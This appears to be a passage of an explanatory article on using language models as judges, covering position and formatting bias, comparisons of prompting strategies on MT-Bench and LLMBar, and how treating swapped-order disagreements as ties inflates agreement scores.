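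Early judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Arbuzov cites an experiment in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of everyday chat questions, and on 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench. Some models did much worse on the harder pairs, with Llama 3.3 70B's rate rising from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent on them. A check on easy questions may therefore miss a judge's sensitivity to order.

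### Nine strategies on five judges

*Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, compares nine strategies on the same items, including swapping and an ordinary prompt as the baseline. With the rubric prompt, the judge had to score five criteria from 1 to 5. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it had to give a step-by-step analysis. Swapping called the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A combined strategy put the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt and ran it in both orders.

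The other four strategies were a majority vote among three calls to the same judge at different temperatures, a panel of judges from different model families, a prompt with a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods. The main tables leave out all four, so they don't show how much an extra call would have helped without the swap.

The first test used 400 pairs from MT-Bench with human verdicts. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, in per cent.

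| Judge | Ordinary | Rubric | Chain-of-thought | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

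Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy gave the best result. It cost about $0.001 per verdict, compared with $0.015 for Claude with the same strategy. The rubric alone had little effect.

The second test used about 200 of the deliberately misleading pairs in LLMBar.

| Judge | Ordinary | Rubric | Chain-of-thought | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
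| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

Swapping lowered every judge's score, and the combined strategy lowered Llama's by 13 points. Chain-of-thought never did worse than the ordinary prompt on either benchmark. It needs only one call, although the written analysis makes that call longer.

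Swapping the order of the answers had little position bias to remove. When Soumik gave the judges two identical answers, the share of verdicts for the first answer and the share for the second differed by at most 0.04. Identical answers are an easy test because a judge can call a tie. Norman and colleagues used different answers and found a clear position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges that Soumik tested. A judge can therefore pass the test with identical answers and still be swayed by position when it compares different answers of similar quality.

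The judges' preference for formatting was much stronger. When two answers had the same content but only one had headings, lists and bold type, the preference for the formatted one was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for the four judges with the strongest preference. That gap is wide, but two people are a small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

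Swapping changed the formatting preference by at most 0.06, as expected for a bias that doesn't depend on order. Chain-of-thought reduced it to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude.

The combined strategy gave Claude its best result on MT-Bench but slightly increased its preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.73. It also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o went from nearly neutral (−0.04) to clearly preferring longer answers (+0.28), and Claude went from preferring shorter answers (−0.12) to preferring longer ones (+0.14). The gains in agreement with people are therefore not evidence that the strategy made the judges less biased.

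### How many of the gains are real?

With 20 comparisons between a strategy and the ordinary prompt, chance alone would make about one look significant. Soumik therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. Soumik reports in some places that three gains on MT-Bench survive the correction and in others that two do.

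The difference comes from using two statistical tests. Both support the combined strategy for Claude (+11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5), but only one supports chain-of-thought for Claude (+7.3). A regression on all the verdicts gives that third gain a p-value of 0.0009, which meets the threshold of 0.0028. McNemar's test, which counts only the items where one prompt was right and the other wrong, gives 0.004, which does not. Chain-of-thought also raised Claude's score by 13 points on LLMBar, which makes the third gain more believable.

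Part of the improvement comes from counting disagreements as ties. People had called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, and a judge's tie counted as correct only on those. With the ordinary prompt, every judge except Claude called at most 17 ties, so those judges were bound to get most of the 97 wrong.

The swap rule either keeps the first call's verdict or replaces it with a tie. Apart from chance differences between calls, it can therefore correct a verdict only by changing it to a tie on a pair that people also called a tie. For Llama, swapping raised the number of ties from 14 to 67. It made 26 wrong verdicts right and 14 right verdicts wrong, a net gain of 3 points, but the judge got no better at choosing between answers.

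On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. The same rule can therefore only lower a judge's score, since it records a tie whenever the judge chooses correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other.

Extra ties probably explain much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from the combined strategy as well. Its ties rose from 17 to 65, more than enough to account for the 30 extra correct verdicts, and swapping alone had already added 4.7 points. Extra ties cannot explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 with the ordinary prompt to 50 with the combined strategy. The better prompt seems to have helped Claude choose a winner in cases it had previously called ties.

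A developer who swaps the order of the answers therefore has to decide how to treat a disagreement between the two verdicts. If ties are possible, the developer can reasonably call a tie. In a ranking of models, giving each answer half a win prevents position from favouring either model. If one answer must be right, it is better to treat a disagreement as a missing verdict. *Rehearse* (2026), a study of AI systems that plan their own research, does this and reports both the share of pairs that received a verdict (coverage) and the accuracy on those pairs. For example, a judge that reaches a verdict on 80 of 100 pairs and gets 68 right has a coverage of 80% and an accuracy of 85%. The other 20 pairs can go to a stronger judge or a person.
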